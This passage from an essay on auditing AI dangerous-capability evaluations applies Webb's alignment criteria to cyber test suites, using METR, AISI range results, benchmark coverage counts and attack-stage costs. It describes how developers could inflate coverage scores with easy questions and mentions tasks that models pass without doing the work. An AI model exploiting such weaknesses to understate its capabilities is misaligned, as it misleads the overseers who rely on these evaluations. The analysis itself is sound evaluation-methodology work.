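Comparing two models takes even more data. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Differences between capable models may be much larger, and would then take fewer tasks to detect. But a developer who uses a dozen tasks to claim that a new model is "no more capable" than the last one has probably shown only that the difference isn't very large.

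### New tasks and repeated attempts

The 59 failures have to be on 59 different tasks. Testers often run a model several times on each task, but repeated runs don't count as separate tasks because they often give the same result. METR, for example, does six independent runs per task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

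Suppose a model attempts ten tasks six times each and never succeeds. Counting runs gives 0 successes out of 60 and an upper bound of 5% on the success rate. Counting tasks gives 0 out of 10 and an upper bound of 26%. If the model tends to do the same thing every time it attempts a task, the 26% bound is much more accurate, because the five repeat runs of each task add almost no information.

Statisticians have a rough correction for this, which Kaur recommends for AI tests. They divide the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ measures how similar results on the same task are. Based on METR's figures, ρ would be about 0.67 if GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the tasks where its results varied. Sixty runs on ten tasks would then be worth about 14 independent tasks. Kaur advises against putting the corrected number into the exact formula for the bound.

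Reports don't always make clear whether a tester counted prompts or answers. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an older model. Anthropic collected five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported four cases in which the model had given a harmful answer, a rate of 4 in 328 prompts. But users receive answers, and readers can't calculate the rate among the 1,640 answers because the report doesn't say how many were harmful.

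Repeated attempts are still worth making because they measure how reliably a model completes a given task. Even a low success rate matters, since an attacker can usually try again. If a model succeeds at an attack one time in ten, a tester who runs it once has a 90% chance of missing the capability. Ten attempts reduce that chance to 35%. An auditor should therefore record both the number of tasks and the number of attempts at each, and never multiply them into one total.

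### The shortage of long tasks

Long tasks come closest to "end-to-end" operations, and suites have few of them. METR's suite of January 2026 has 228 tasks, 31 of which take a human expert eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others.

Under Webb's rule, 31 tasks would be about five times what a category needs, but METR is less satisfied. It more than doubled the number of long tasks, from 14 to 31, and its estimates became more precise. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the uncertainty range fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. The new estimate was 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729, and METR still described such ranges as "very wide". Since May 2026, METR has also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite.

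AISI's suite of short cyber tasks has exactly six that take eight hours or more. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt when AISI limited how much text it could process, and also solved the sixth without the limit. These long tasks would meet Webb's minimum if they formed their own category, but AISI lists their small number as a reason for uncertainty, because a bigger sample might include long tasks that models find harder or easier. A perfect score on six tasks is compatible with a true success rate of 61% on similar tasks. Perfect scores also don't distinguish the two models, and since the longest task takes 12 hours, the suite can't show how long a task would have to be before they began to fail.

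Broken tasks also matter more in small categories. One broken task among 42 makes little difference, but removing one from a category of six puts it below Webb's minimum. When METR enlarged its suite, it removed 15 tasks and revised 53. METR says the problems were generally confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or easy ways for a model to get the points without doing the work. Caban cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten benchmarks for AI agents. In one of the seven, a set of airline bookings, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks.

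### When a long attack counts as one task

AISI also tests models on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. In one of them, The Last Ones, the model has to steal data from a protected database on a company network of about 20 computers. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI reports how many each model completes.

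A task is a separately scored item and AISI scores the steps, so an auditor might count 32 tasks in a single range. The three categories in the example list need only 18 hits in total, so that range might satisfy Webb's rule for the whole threshold.

However, the steps depend on each other. AISI describes its ranges as "sequential attack chains", so a model that gets stuck at one step may never reach the next. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. If a run ends after 16 steps, the remaining 16 can't be counted as 16 separate failures, because the model may not have had a chance to try most of them.

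Another AISI range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial control systems. When Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April 2026, AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers. An auditor who counted every step as a task would have recorded the steps against industrial equipment as failures, even though the model never got to attempt them.

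The Last Ones is therefore one task, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls it "a single long-horizon cyber range task". Kaur applies the same principle to human testers, counting an expert's hundred messages to a model as one trial if each is based on the last reply. Conversely, METR would not call a thousand separate one-hour maths problems a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them at the same time. A workable rule for auditors is to count two pieces of work as separate tasks if the system can attempt each of them whatever happens on the other.

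A range can still produce hits on several objectives, because the attack includes reconnaissance, exploitation, lateral movement and data theft. These four exceed Webb's limit of three objectives per item, so an auditor would need to raise the limit for such long tasks. Raising it makes the separate count of distinct tasks even more important.

The results on The Last Ones show that ten attempts can be too few to tell which model is better. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in 3 of its 10 attempts, with an average of 22 steps. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of the model, which succeeded in 6 of 10. The 95% confidence intervals, about 7% to 65% and about 26% to 88%, overlap so much that these attempts alone don't show that the newer version was better, though it also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. For GPT-5.5,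 The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported 2 successes in 10 and AISI later reported 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Even a perfect record on one range is limited evidence of a capability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Luck can't explain those results, but a setup error had given both models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. All 23 successful runs began with that advantage, and more runs with the same setup would have too. A different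 range probably wouldn't have had the same fault.

Runs are much easier to add than ranges. Mathur reports that AISI put the median cost of a successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra at $168, whereas experts have to design and build every new network. In May 2026 AISI had only two ranges, so it left them out of its time-horizon estimates. It has since built harder ones, and six would be enough for Webb's rule. An upper bound of 5% would require 59 ranges and a failure on every one. If each were as long as The Last Ones, a human expert would need about 1,180 hours to complete them all once. For attacks of this length, a developer will probably need evidence beyond a count of failures to show that a model lacks the capability.

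## How much of what the threshold names is tested at all?

The example suite has at least six tasks in every category, but five of its twelve objectives have no tasks. Webb's range-of-knowledge criterion is meant to find such gaps. It measures the share of a category's objectives that have at least one task. Webb sets the minimum at 50% and counts shares from 40% up to that minimum as "weakly met".

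Webb chose 50% because he assumed that a test should cover over half of the knowledge in a standard. The cut-off also makes it more likely that a pupil has to know about more than one objective to pass. Suppose a standard has four objectives and six items, and the pass mark is four correct answers. If all six items are on one objective, a pupil who knows nothing else can pass. If there are two items on each of three objectives, a pupil has to know at least two of the objectives.

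Webb also points out that limiting the number of items limits how many objectives a test can cover, so the criterion is harder to meet when a state has a long list of objectives. AI suites can include more items, because a school test has to fit into a few hours of a pupil's time, while a model can work on tasks for days. Most of the effort goes into writing the tasks, and range requires only one per objective.

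The example suite scores as follows.

| Category | Objectives | Objectives with a task | Range | Verdict | Untested objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 4 | 3 | 75% | Met | Delivery |
| Staying and moving | 5 | 2 | 40% | Weakly met | Persistence, evasion, command and control |
| Achieving the aim | 3 | 2 | 67% | Met | Disruption |

No category fails, though "staying and moving" is at the bottom of the weak band and would fail if the auditor had split evasion into two objectives. The weak band allows for rating errors, but the raters of this suite agree on every match, so the three gaps in that category are real. A model could be excellent at hiding in a network for months, and the suite would not detect it. It is a separate question whether 50% is enough to support a claim that a model *lacks* a capability.

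School tests have often done badly on range. Martone and Sireci report that range and depth were the weakest areas for the mathematics tests in Webb's 1999 study. Rothman, Slattery and colleagues (2002), in *Benchmarking and alignment of standards and testing*, found a similar problem when they applied the Achieve method to a sample of state tests. Individual items matched the standards reasonably well, but whole tests tended to measure only a few of the less challenging standards and objectives. AI suites could easily have the same fault, since tasks that are easy to build and score probably don't cover the whole threshold.

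### Equal weights

The 50% rule gives every objective in a category equal weight. In "achieving the aim", the suite would score 67% whichever of the three objectives it left out. It leaves out disruption, which is a serious gap if the attacker is a saboteur but hardly matters if the attacker is a thief.

An auditor could give the objectives different weights, but it is probably better to keep the simple percentage and name the untested objectives next to it, as the table does. Readers with different attackers in mind can then judge which gaps are serious. Weights can change the result, so a developer could choose ones that make its suite look better. For example, if disruption counts three times as much as each of the other two objectives, the suite covers two parts out of five, and its range falls from 67% to 40%.

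### One question is enough

Range also doesn't measure how many tasks test each objective or what those tasks involve. A developer who saw the table above could add five multiple-choice questions, one for each untested objective. For persistence, the question might be which of four settings makes a program restart after a reboot. All three categories would then score 100%, although the suite still wouldn't have a task that requires the model to carry out any of the five objectives. A model might need only introductory textbook knowledge to answer all five questions correctly.

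The added questions would lower the suite's balance index in every category and its share of sufficiently demanding tasks, but an auditor who reported only range would report no gaps. A developer could also produce this result without intending to mislead, for example by adding a ready-made network security quiz that happens to get a hit on nearly every objective.

One way to close the loophole is to count an objective only if at least one of its tasks is as demanding as the objective itself. For the example suite this changes the results considerably:

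- "getting in" stays at 75%, because each of its three tested objectives has at least two such tasks;
- "staying and moving" falls to 20%, because all three lateral movement tasks are too easy;
- "achieving the aim" falls to 33%, because both exfiltration tasks are too easy.

Two of the three categories now fail. The five extra questions would make no difference, because they only require recall (level 1) and all five untested objectives are at level 3. This stricter count differs from Webb's method, which measures range and depth separately so that a state can see which one falls short. An auditor should therefore report the stricter count together with the ordinary range figure.

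### Tasks that match part of an objective

A task can also be demanding enough but cover only part of its objective. Martone and Sireci describe this as a limitation of Webb's 1999 study, in which a broad objective counted as assessed once it had one item, however much of the objective the test left out. Evasion in the example list has this problem, because its objective is to avoid detection by the target's defences, which might include antivirus software, network monitoring and a security team. Evasion would count as covered if the suite had one difficult task in which a model gets a program past the antivirus software.

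Splitting evasion into smaller objectives would help, but that changes the other scores too. The Achieve method instead has experts grade how well each item matches its objective. Martone and Sireci list five grades:

- 2: the item clearly matches the objective;
- 1A: the objective is too broad for experts to tell how well the item matches;
- 1B: the item tests only part of an objective that combines several things;
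- 1C: the item matches, but the objective is too specific to cover everything the item requires;
- 0: the item doesn't match.

The experts grade every item twice on this scale, once for content and once for performance. For performance, they compare the verb in the objective with what the item makes the pupil do. The antivirus task would get 1B for content, because it covers one defence out of several. The multiple-choice question about persistence might do quite well for content, because it is on the right subject. But it should get a poor grade for performance, because the objective is to *keep* access and the question only requires the model to *recognise* a setting.

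The grades can also reveal faults in the list of objectives. Many grades of 1A mean that the objectives are too general. A state with this problem would have reason to rewrite its standards, which takes years. But the auditor of an AI suite usually wrote the objectives, so they can correct them and have the raters start again.

Achieve sets no acceptable level for these grades. Its experts consider them together and write a summary. It does set fixed bands for range, calling 0.50 to 0.66 acceptable and anything above 0.67 good. But range counts every objective with at least one item, so a partial match raises it as much as a full one. An auditor who wants the grades to affect the score could report two percentages, one for objectives with any match and one for objectives with at least one clear match. If both exfiltration tasks in the example suite only involve copying one small file, they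 might get 1B, and the range for "achieving the aim" would then be 67% by the first count and 33% by the second.

### Six public benchmarks and the EU's list

Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that counted matches in a way similar to Webb's, though it didn't use his criteria, so it shows how the range rule works on real data. It matched the questions to a list of 13 capabilities and 9 propensities from the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. Propensities are tendencies such as making things up or treating groups of people unfairly. The questions came from six public benchmarks whose results AI developers often report. MMLU, a set of academic and professional exam questions, supplied 59% of them, and BBQ, a test for social bias, supplied 30%.

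An AI model did most of the matching. Five researchers first labelled a sample of 597 questions with every capability and propensity they thought each one tested. They had practised together on 20 questions, and at least two of them independently labelled about a fifth of the sample. They settled disagreements by discussion. They then had three AI models label the same sample. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the human labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini then labelled the full set.

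It found these numbers of questions for the 13 capabilities.

| Capability | Questions |
|---|---|
| Processing several kinds of media | 9,502 |
| Long-horizon planning | 851 |
| Manipulation, persuasion and deception | 642 |
| Controlling physical systems | 277 |
| Using tools and computers | 191 |
| Adaptive learning | 169 |
| Offensive cyber | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 17 |
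| Reasoning about itself | 11 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication and self-improvement | 0 |
| AI research and development | 0 |

These add up to 11,696 matches, so at most 6% of the questions test any capability on the list. Most of the others test propensities. Caban's figures of 61.6% for hallucination (making things up) and 31.2% for unreliable performance agree with the analysis. Each is an average over the six benchmarks, and a question can count towards several propensities, so the two figures are not parts of one total. The share for hallucination ranges from 7% of the questions in BBQ to 93% in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. When all the questions are pooled, 54% test for hallucination, 29% for social bias and 19% for unreliable performance.

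This collection of benchmarks easily passes Webb's rule. Ten of the 13 capabilities have at least one question, a range of 77%. If each capability needed six questions to count, only autonomy would drop out, and the range would still be 69%. Even CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday common sense, passes on its own because it covers seven of the 13 capabilities, or 54%. Weapons, autonomy and the control of physical systems are among those seven because of one question each. Nobody would use a common-sense benchmark to decide whether a model can help build a weapon, so a pass on range can mean very little.

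The small shares are also a poor measure of the gap. The 31 questions on offensive cyber make up only 0.02% of the total, largely because MMLU and BBQ are so big. A suite of 31 realistic attacks would be quite useful however many other questions were included. But 29 of the 31 are exam questions from MMLU, and the High cyber level is about automating real operations.

Grouping capabilities together can hide gaps in what is tested. The researchers also sorted the labels under four large risks and counted 1,595 questions under "cyber offence". Of these, 1,353 concern lawlessness, a model's tendency to disregard legal or ethical limits. A model can give law-abiding answers and still be able to write an exploit when asked.

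### How reliable the matching is

The kappa of 0.75 is reassuring about common labels but provides almost no evidence about rare ones. If 31 of the 194,955 questions concern offensive cyber, a sample of 597 drawn the way the researchers drew theirs would contain 0.1 of them on average, so there was probably none in the sample for the humans and the model to disagree about. The same applies to weapons and autonomy, which are among the capabilities that matter most for thresholds.

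Some of the labels look too generous. Most of the 9,502 questions on processing several kinds of media come from MMLU, and the researchers concede that the majority only mention something visual in words, such as a diagram in a geometry problem. Many of these would get 0 on Achieve's scale. Gemini also labelled a puzzle about pushing a boulder to a goal in 16 moves as long-horizon planning. The puzzle partly fits, but few people would call 16 moves a long horizon, and the full label also includes forecasting and strategising.

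In HLE, a set of very hard questions written by experts, Gemini labeled 1,852 questions as testing for hallucination and the same number as testing a model's tendency to cause harm. The researchers read the second figure as a sign that HLE's makers gave harm a high priority. The identical counts could also mean that Gemini gave most of the questions the same set of labels without closely analyzing what each one tests.

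The researchers argue that generous labelling makes their conclusions safer, because real coverage must be even thinner than they report. That is reasonable for the large counts, but the labelling could still have missed questions on the rare capabilities. Someone could check this fairly easily by searching the six benchmarks by hand for such questions.

The six benchmarks are also a small part of what exists. Caban writes that the three capabilities with no questions have zero coverage "across the entire public benchmark corpus", but the researchers don't claim this. They chose well-known benchmarks and accept that other safety benchmarks exist. They also left out the private tests that developers run themselves or commission from organisations such as METR. Developers often use those tests to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, so the zeros are not evidence of a gap in any developer's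 own suite. An auditor would need access to that suite to check for one.

### Searching for gaps

Matching tasks to a list of objectives can only reveal which of the listed objectives go untested. A search tool lets an auditor also check objectives that nobody has written down yet. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents one that covers more than 20 public benchmark suites. The user describes a use in ordinary words. A language model writes three sample questions for it in different formats, and the tool finds the most similar questions among about 70,000. The same model then removes results that are clearly off topic. A search takes about five seconds on average.

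This speed makes it practical to change one detail of a search at a time. When Diddee and colleagues changed "programming in Python" to "programming in Go", they found far fewer relevant questions. A high score on "programming" in these benchmarks may therefore mostly measure Python. The auditor of a cyber suite could search in the same way for tasks about hiding from antivirus software, then from network monitoring, then from security staff. A sharp drop at any point would show that the suite covers only part of evasion.

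The tool is better at finding relevant questions than at showing that none exist. When it returned 20 results, an AI judge rated 89% of them at least partly relevant for broad topics and 84% for general skills, but only 56% for specific applications. Objectives such as "gain control of a second computer on a defended network" are closer to specific applications. Diddee and colleagues also had ten language technology specialists check results, with three people rating each one, and report that this confirmed the tool's precision.

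Finding gaps, however, depends on how many of the relevant questions the tool misses, and in a test on broad topics it found only 42% of them. Diddee and colleagues consider this figure conservative, because some topics overlap, such as high-school and college chemistry, and a good result for one counted as a miss for the other. Even so, when a search finds nothing, someone still has to check the suite by hand before concluding that it has a gap.

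The code is public, so a developer could probably adapt it to a private suite. The tool compares pieces of text, and the files of a practice network may not mention what the model has to do there. Someone would therefore first have to write a short description of each simulated attack, and the search could find only the skills that the description mentions.

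## Are the tasks spread evenly, and should they be?

An objective with a single task counts as much toward range as one with two dozen. In "getting in", exploitation has 24 of the 42 tasks and reconnaissance has four, so a model's result in that category depends mostly on how well it exploits flaws. Webb's criterion for this unevenness is balance of representation. The National Academies' *Keeping Score* (1999) argues that balance can stop tests from covering only the parts of a curriculum that are easy to assess. Designers of cybersecurity tests face the same temptation, since a puzzle with one planted flaw is much easier to build and score than a network monitored by a security team.

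### How the index works

Martone and Sireci give the formula for the balance index of one category:

balance = 1 − ½ × Σ |1/O − I_k/H|

Here O is the number of objectives with at least one hit, I_k is the number of hits on objective k, and H is the total number of hits in the category. If the hits were spread evenly, each objective's share would be 1/O. Its actual share is I_k/H. The formula adds up the absolute differences between these two shares, then halves the sum because any surplus on one objective is counted again as a shortfall on others.

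Three objectives in "getting in" have tasks, so an even share of the 42 hits is 14 each. Vulnerability discovery has exactly 14, exploitation has ten too many, and reconnaissance has ten too few. Each of these two gaps is 10/42, or 0.24. The index is 1 minus half their sum, or 0.76. It is therefore the share of hits that would not have to move to make the spread even.

"Staying and moving", with three and nine hits, scores 0.75, and "achieving the aim", with four and two, scores 0.83. All three categories meet Webb's minimum of 0.7. The mathematics tests in his 1999 study also met this criterion, according to Martone and Sireci.

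The cut-off lets one objective take a larger share of the hits when fewer objectives have any. At an index of 0.7, one objective can have 30 percentage points more than an even share, which is 80% of the hits if two objectives have any, 63% if three do, and 50% if five do. The lowest possible index also depends on the number of objectives with hits. With two, it can't fall below 0.5, so the 0.75 for "staying and moving" is only halfway between the worst possible spread and a perfect one.

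The balance index can still reveal faults that range misses. Researchers matched six public benchmarks to the EU's list of 13 capabilities, and the benchmarks had a range of 77%. But their balance index would be only 0.29 if the whole list were treated as one category, because 81% of the matches were on a single capability.

### How better suites can score worse

If the developer adds the five easy multiple-choice questions described earlier, one for each untested objective, range rises to 100% in every category, but balance falls. "Getting in" now has four objectives with 4, 14, 24 and 1 hits, and its index drops from 0.76 to 0.62. "Staying and moving" drops from 0.75 to 0.60. Both categories go from a pass to "weakly met", even though the suite keeps all its original tasks and covers slightly more than before.

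This happens because the index leaves out objectives with no tasks but counts an objective with one task as badly neglected. An auditor could avoid the problem by including every objective in the category and giving the untested ones a share of zero.

| Category | Webb's index | Webb's index with five added questions | Index over all objectives | Index over all objectives with five added questions |
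|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Staying and moving | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Achieving the aim | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| All twelve objectives together | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

When the index is calculated over all objectives, adding the five questions to the suite raises every score, as it should. No category of the original suite reaches 0.7 by this method, and all twelve objectives together score 0.47. The disadvantage is that the new index combines balance and range, which Webb kept separate. An auditor who prefers his version should at least always report the range figure with it.

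Both versions have another flaw. If the developer adds 18 good exploitation tasks to the original suite, Webb's index for "getting in" falls to 0.63. If the developer instead deletes 30 tasks, leaving four for each tested objective, the index rises to its maximum of 1, even though the smaller suite provides clearly worse evidence about exploitation and no better evidence about anything else.

The criterion makes more sense for a school test, where each extra algebra question takes the place of one on geometry. In an AI suite, extra exploitation tasks do harm only if someone combines all the results into one score. A model that solves all 24 exploitation tasks and nothing else gets 57% in "getting in". If the developer instead averages the success rates for the three tested objectives, the model gets 33%. A developer who reports each objective separately avoids the problem but still needs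 enough tasks for each one.

Counting hits also gives a ten-minute puzzle the same weight as a two-day attack. Forte notes that Webb's 1997 version of the criterion allowed weight to depend on the time an activity takes. If the nine privilege escalation tasks take a human expert 20 minutes each and the three lateral movement tasks take an hour each, both objectives get three hours, so the spread is even by time. An auditor of a suite with a few very long tasks should probably report both the hit count and the time for each objective.

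### What the stages of an attack cost

Security analysts have two common ways of describing the parts of a cyberattack. The Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides an attack into seven stages. ATT&CK, a catalogue from the non-profit MITRE Corporation, is more detailed and draws on observed attacks. It lists attackers' goals, or *tactics*, such as exfiltration, and specific methods, or *techniques*, such as emailing a malicious attachment to a chosen victim. Tactics and techniques correspond roughly to Webb's categories and objectives, so an auditor could use ATT&CK as a ready-made list that wasn't written to fit a particular test suite.

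Researchers at Google DeepMind used both in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025). They wanted to find the stages at which AI could save attackers the most effort and to test models on those. They analysed more than 12,000 recorded cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks, along with databases of major incidents. From these they chose seven types of attack that are common, harmful and likely to become easier with AI:

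- phishing;
- malware;
- denial of service, which floods a target with traffic;
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications;
- SQL injection, which slips commands into a website's database;
- zero-day attacks;
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page.

Next they looked for *bottlenecks*, the stages that are hardest for the attacker. They drew on detailed records of real breaches, then checked the results with a survey. Ten security experts at Google estimated the working days and money needed to repeat thirteen major attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet and WannaCry, assuming that a Google security specialist of median skill did the work without AI. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total.

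The table shows each stage's average share of the cost and the number of techniques the researchers say their test suite covers.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Average share of cost | Techniques covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 19% | 5 |
| Weaponization | Builds the tools for the attack | 36% | 4 |
| Delivery | Gets them to the target | 8% | 4 |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to gain access | 10% | 8 |
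| Installation | Secures lasting access | 3% | 3 |
| Command and control | Directs the compromised computers from outside | 6% | 4 |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, changes or destroys something | 18% | 4 |

The suite has 50 challenges from the private library of the company Pattern Labs. In each one, the model has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Rodriguez and colleagues don't say how many challenges test each skill, but they give success rates for four groups of skills. If each challenge belongs to one group, only one set of whole numbers fits those rates and the total of 11 solved: 16 challenges on exploiting vulnerabilities, 15 on operational security (avoiding detection and hiding who is responsible), 10 on developing malware and 9 on reconnaissance. The balance index is 0.88 both for these numbers and for the 32 techniques in the table.

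The researchers conclude that existing evaluations pay much attention to exploitation and often overlook reconnaissance, evasion and persistence, where AI shows "significant potential". They give no count of tasks by stage to support the claim about existing evaluations. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) did count topics in several common cybersecurity benchmarks for their *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*. They found far too much on application security, which concerns flaws in software, and too little on security operations, which covers daily monitoring and response. That fits the claim only loosely, because they sorted questions by field of security work, not by attack stage, and most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests.

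The evidence for "significant potential" is also mixed. Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 40% of the operational security challenges but only 11% of the reconnaissance challenges and 6% of the exploitation challenges. The case for reconnaissance therefore probably rests more on records of real attackers using AI for it. Later models have completed attacks on whole simulated networks, so these success rates are long out of date.

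Even the 40% may be a poor measure of evasion itself. The model solved six of the ten challenges at the two easiest difficulty levels and only five of the other 40. The researchers give results by skill and by difficulty, but not by both together. If many of the operational security challenges were easy, the model may have done better on them for that reason rather than because of the stage of the attack. The researchers suggest another reason, that these challenges depend less on long sequences of exactly correct commands.

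### Two suites from 2026

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models help with harmless security requests and refuse dangerous ones. For each of 430 pieces of vulnerable software, a model is asked to explain a flaw, write a *proof of concept* that shows the flaw is real, and write an exploit that does damage. These three phases have 430 requests each, so the balance index over them is 1.

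The benchmark's balance looks very different when its requests are matched to the twelve objectives of the example list. Nearly all of its 1,290 requests would probably count as vulnerability discovery or exploitation. If all of them did, the index over the twelve objectives would be 0.17, however the raters divided the requests between those two. This shows that a balance score means little without the list of objectives used to calculate it. The low score isn't a fault here, because the benchmark is about refusals.

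Saebo and colleagues could check answers automatically for only 401 of the requests: 190 explanations, 125 proofs of concept and 86 exploits. They chose requests for which a reliable check was feasible. Balance is supposed to expose this kind of preference for tasks that are easy to test, but the balance index for the checked requests is still 0.86.

The checked requests also differ in danger as well as phase. Three security experts rated each proof of concept from 1 to 4 by how close it would bring an attacker to doing real harm. Level 1 tasks make up 45% of the checked explanations but 3% of the checked exploits, while level 4 tasks make up 18% of the explanations and 48% of the exploits. A model's success rates on explanations and exploits therefore come from different mixtures of flaws, which makes comparing them unfair even though the ratings measure danger and not difficulty. It would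 be better to compare phases only on software for which Saebo and colleagues can check both.

Stage and difficulty overlap more directly in *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026), a suite of 81 tasks about computer-controlled power-grid substations. The model must read configuration files in 30 tasks, analyse recorded network traffic in another 30, and act on a simulated device in the other 21, for example by opening a circuit breaker. The index over these three types is 0.93.

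Keppler and colleagues also map the tasks to four tactics from the industrial-systems version of ATT&CK. Most of the easier tasks test discovery and collection, which are ways of gathering information. Evasion and impact (disrupting the physical process) appear mostly in the harder tasks. They occur only in the 21 tasks with a live device, so the index over the four tactics could be at most 0.76, even if every one of those tasks tested evasion or impact. The actual index must be lower, because some of the live tasks are about gathering information.

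If a model fails the evasion tasks in such a suite, an auditor can't tell whether it is bad at evasion, bad at hard tasks in general, or just lacking the right tools. With little more than a command line, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 succeeded on 96% of the configuration-file tasks and 60% of the live ones. With specialised tools for the substation's protocols, it succeeded on 95% and 98%, so its apparent weakness at the later stages of an attack was mostly due to a lack of suitable tools.

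The balance index can't show any of this because it counts easy and hard hits equally. An auditor can check for the problem with a grid of tasks by stage and difficulty. If a stage has only easy tasks or only hard ones, its success rate isn't comparable with those of other stages.

### Comparing the suite with intended weights

An even spread is a reasonable default when nobody knows which objectives matter most. But the experts at Google estimated that weaponization costs eleven times as much as installation, and there seems little reason for a suite to give the two equal space. If one stage stops most attackers, a developer has good reason to concentrate on it.

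Forte makes a similar objection about schools. She applies the criterion across categories, whereas Martone and Sireci's formula works within one. A test with five categories would then have to give each about 20% of the points, even if the state had good reasons to teach some of them more. She proposes instead comparing the shares that raters find with those in the test's blueprint, the plan that sets how much each part should count. Her proposal is close to Webb's 1997 version of the criterion. Petit and Gong (2002) give the example of a state that set weights of 35% for physical science, 40% for life science and 25% for earth and space science.

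The formula needs only one change, which is to replace the even share with the intended weight of each objective, w_k:

weighted balance = 1 − ½ × Σ |w_k − I_k/H|

The sum now also includes untested objectives, because each has a weight even if it has no tasks. With the cost shares as weights, the index for the 32 techniques in the Google DeepMind suite falls from 0.88 to 0.68, or "weakly met". Exploitation has a quarter of the techniques but a tenth of the cost, while weaponization has an eighth of the techniques but over a third of the cost. A count of techniques is only a rough substitute for a count of tasks, but weighting by cost clearly lowers the index.

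The same costs can be used to set weights for "getting in". Reconnaissance, exploitation and delivery are in both lists. Weaponization isn't in the example list, so its cost has to be assigned to items that are. There is more than one way to do this, because building an attack can involve both finding a flaw and writing the code to exploit it. The table compares equal weights with the weights from two ways of dividing that cost.

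| Objective | Share of the 42 tasks | Equal weights | Weaponization split evenly between discovery and exploitation | Weaponization counted entirely as discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 9.5% | 25% | 26.2% | 26.2% |
| Vulnerability discovery | 33.3% | 25% | 24.5% | 49.1% |
| Exploitation | 57.1% | 25% | 37.9% | 13.4% |
| Delivery | 0% | 25% | 11.3% | 11.3% |
| **Balance index** | | **0.60** | **0.72** | **0.56** |

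The category passes if the cost is split evenly and fails if all of it falls on discovery. Either split is defensible, because an attacker who uses known flaws spends little on discovery, while one who needs a new flaw for every target may spend most of the budget on it. The auditor has to choose between them based on the threat model, and should record the choice before counting the tasks. Forte similarly warns that a blueprint is a fair standard only if it reflects sensible intentions, which someone has to check.

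The costs are also uncertain. At most two experts estimated each attack's costs from scratch, and a single attack can change the averages a lot. Without the SolarWinds breach of 2020, the share for actions on objectives falls from 18% to 11%. The estimates also assume an attacker without AI. If models make weaponization cheap, the bottleneck will move to another stage and the weights will be out of date.

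Weights can be based on things other than cost. Rodriguez and colleagues also weight individual techniques by how often real attackers use them. That suits a company deciding which defences to buy. It seems a poor guide for a threshold about severe harm, because the most common attacks are rarely the most destructive, and a saboteur's techniques might get almost no weight.

With this much room for judgment, a difference of a few hundredths around 0.7 shouldn't decide anything. Traynor (2014) notes in *Examining Alignment Indices' Validity as Measures of Test Content Representativeness* that little external evidence shows that such indices measure how well a test represents its subject, even in schools, where they have been used for much longer. A category can also pass despite a serious gap. The one that scores 0.72 in the table has no delivery tasks, but it passes because an objective with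 a weight of 11% can lower the index by only 0.11 when it has no tasks.

The weights are more useful for deciding which tasks to write next. With the even split, the developer could keep all 24 exploitation tasks and reach the intended balance without deleting anything, by adding about 13 tasks on reconnaissance, one or two on vulnerability discovery and seven on delivery.

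## How is the cognitive demand of a task rated?

Webb's remaining criterion, depth-of-knowledge consistency, accounts for how demanding a task is, which range and balance do not. To apply it, raters need a single scale of cognitive demand for both tasks and objectives.

### Webb's four levels

Webb (2002), in *Depth-of-Knowledge Levels for Four Content Areas*, describes his scale separately for language arts, mathematics, science and social studies. The science version is the closest to technical work:

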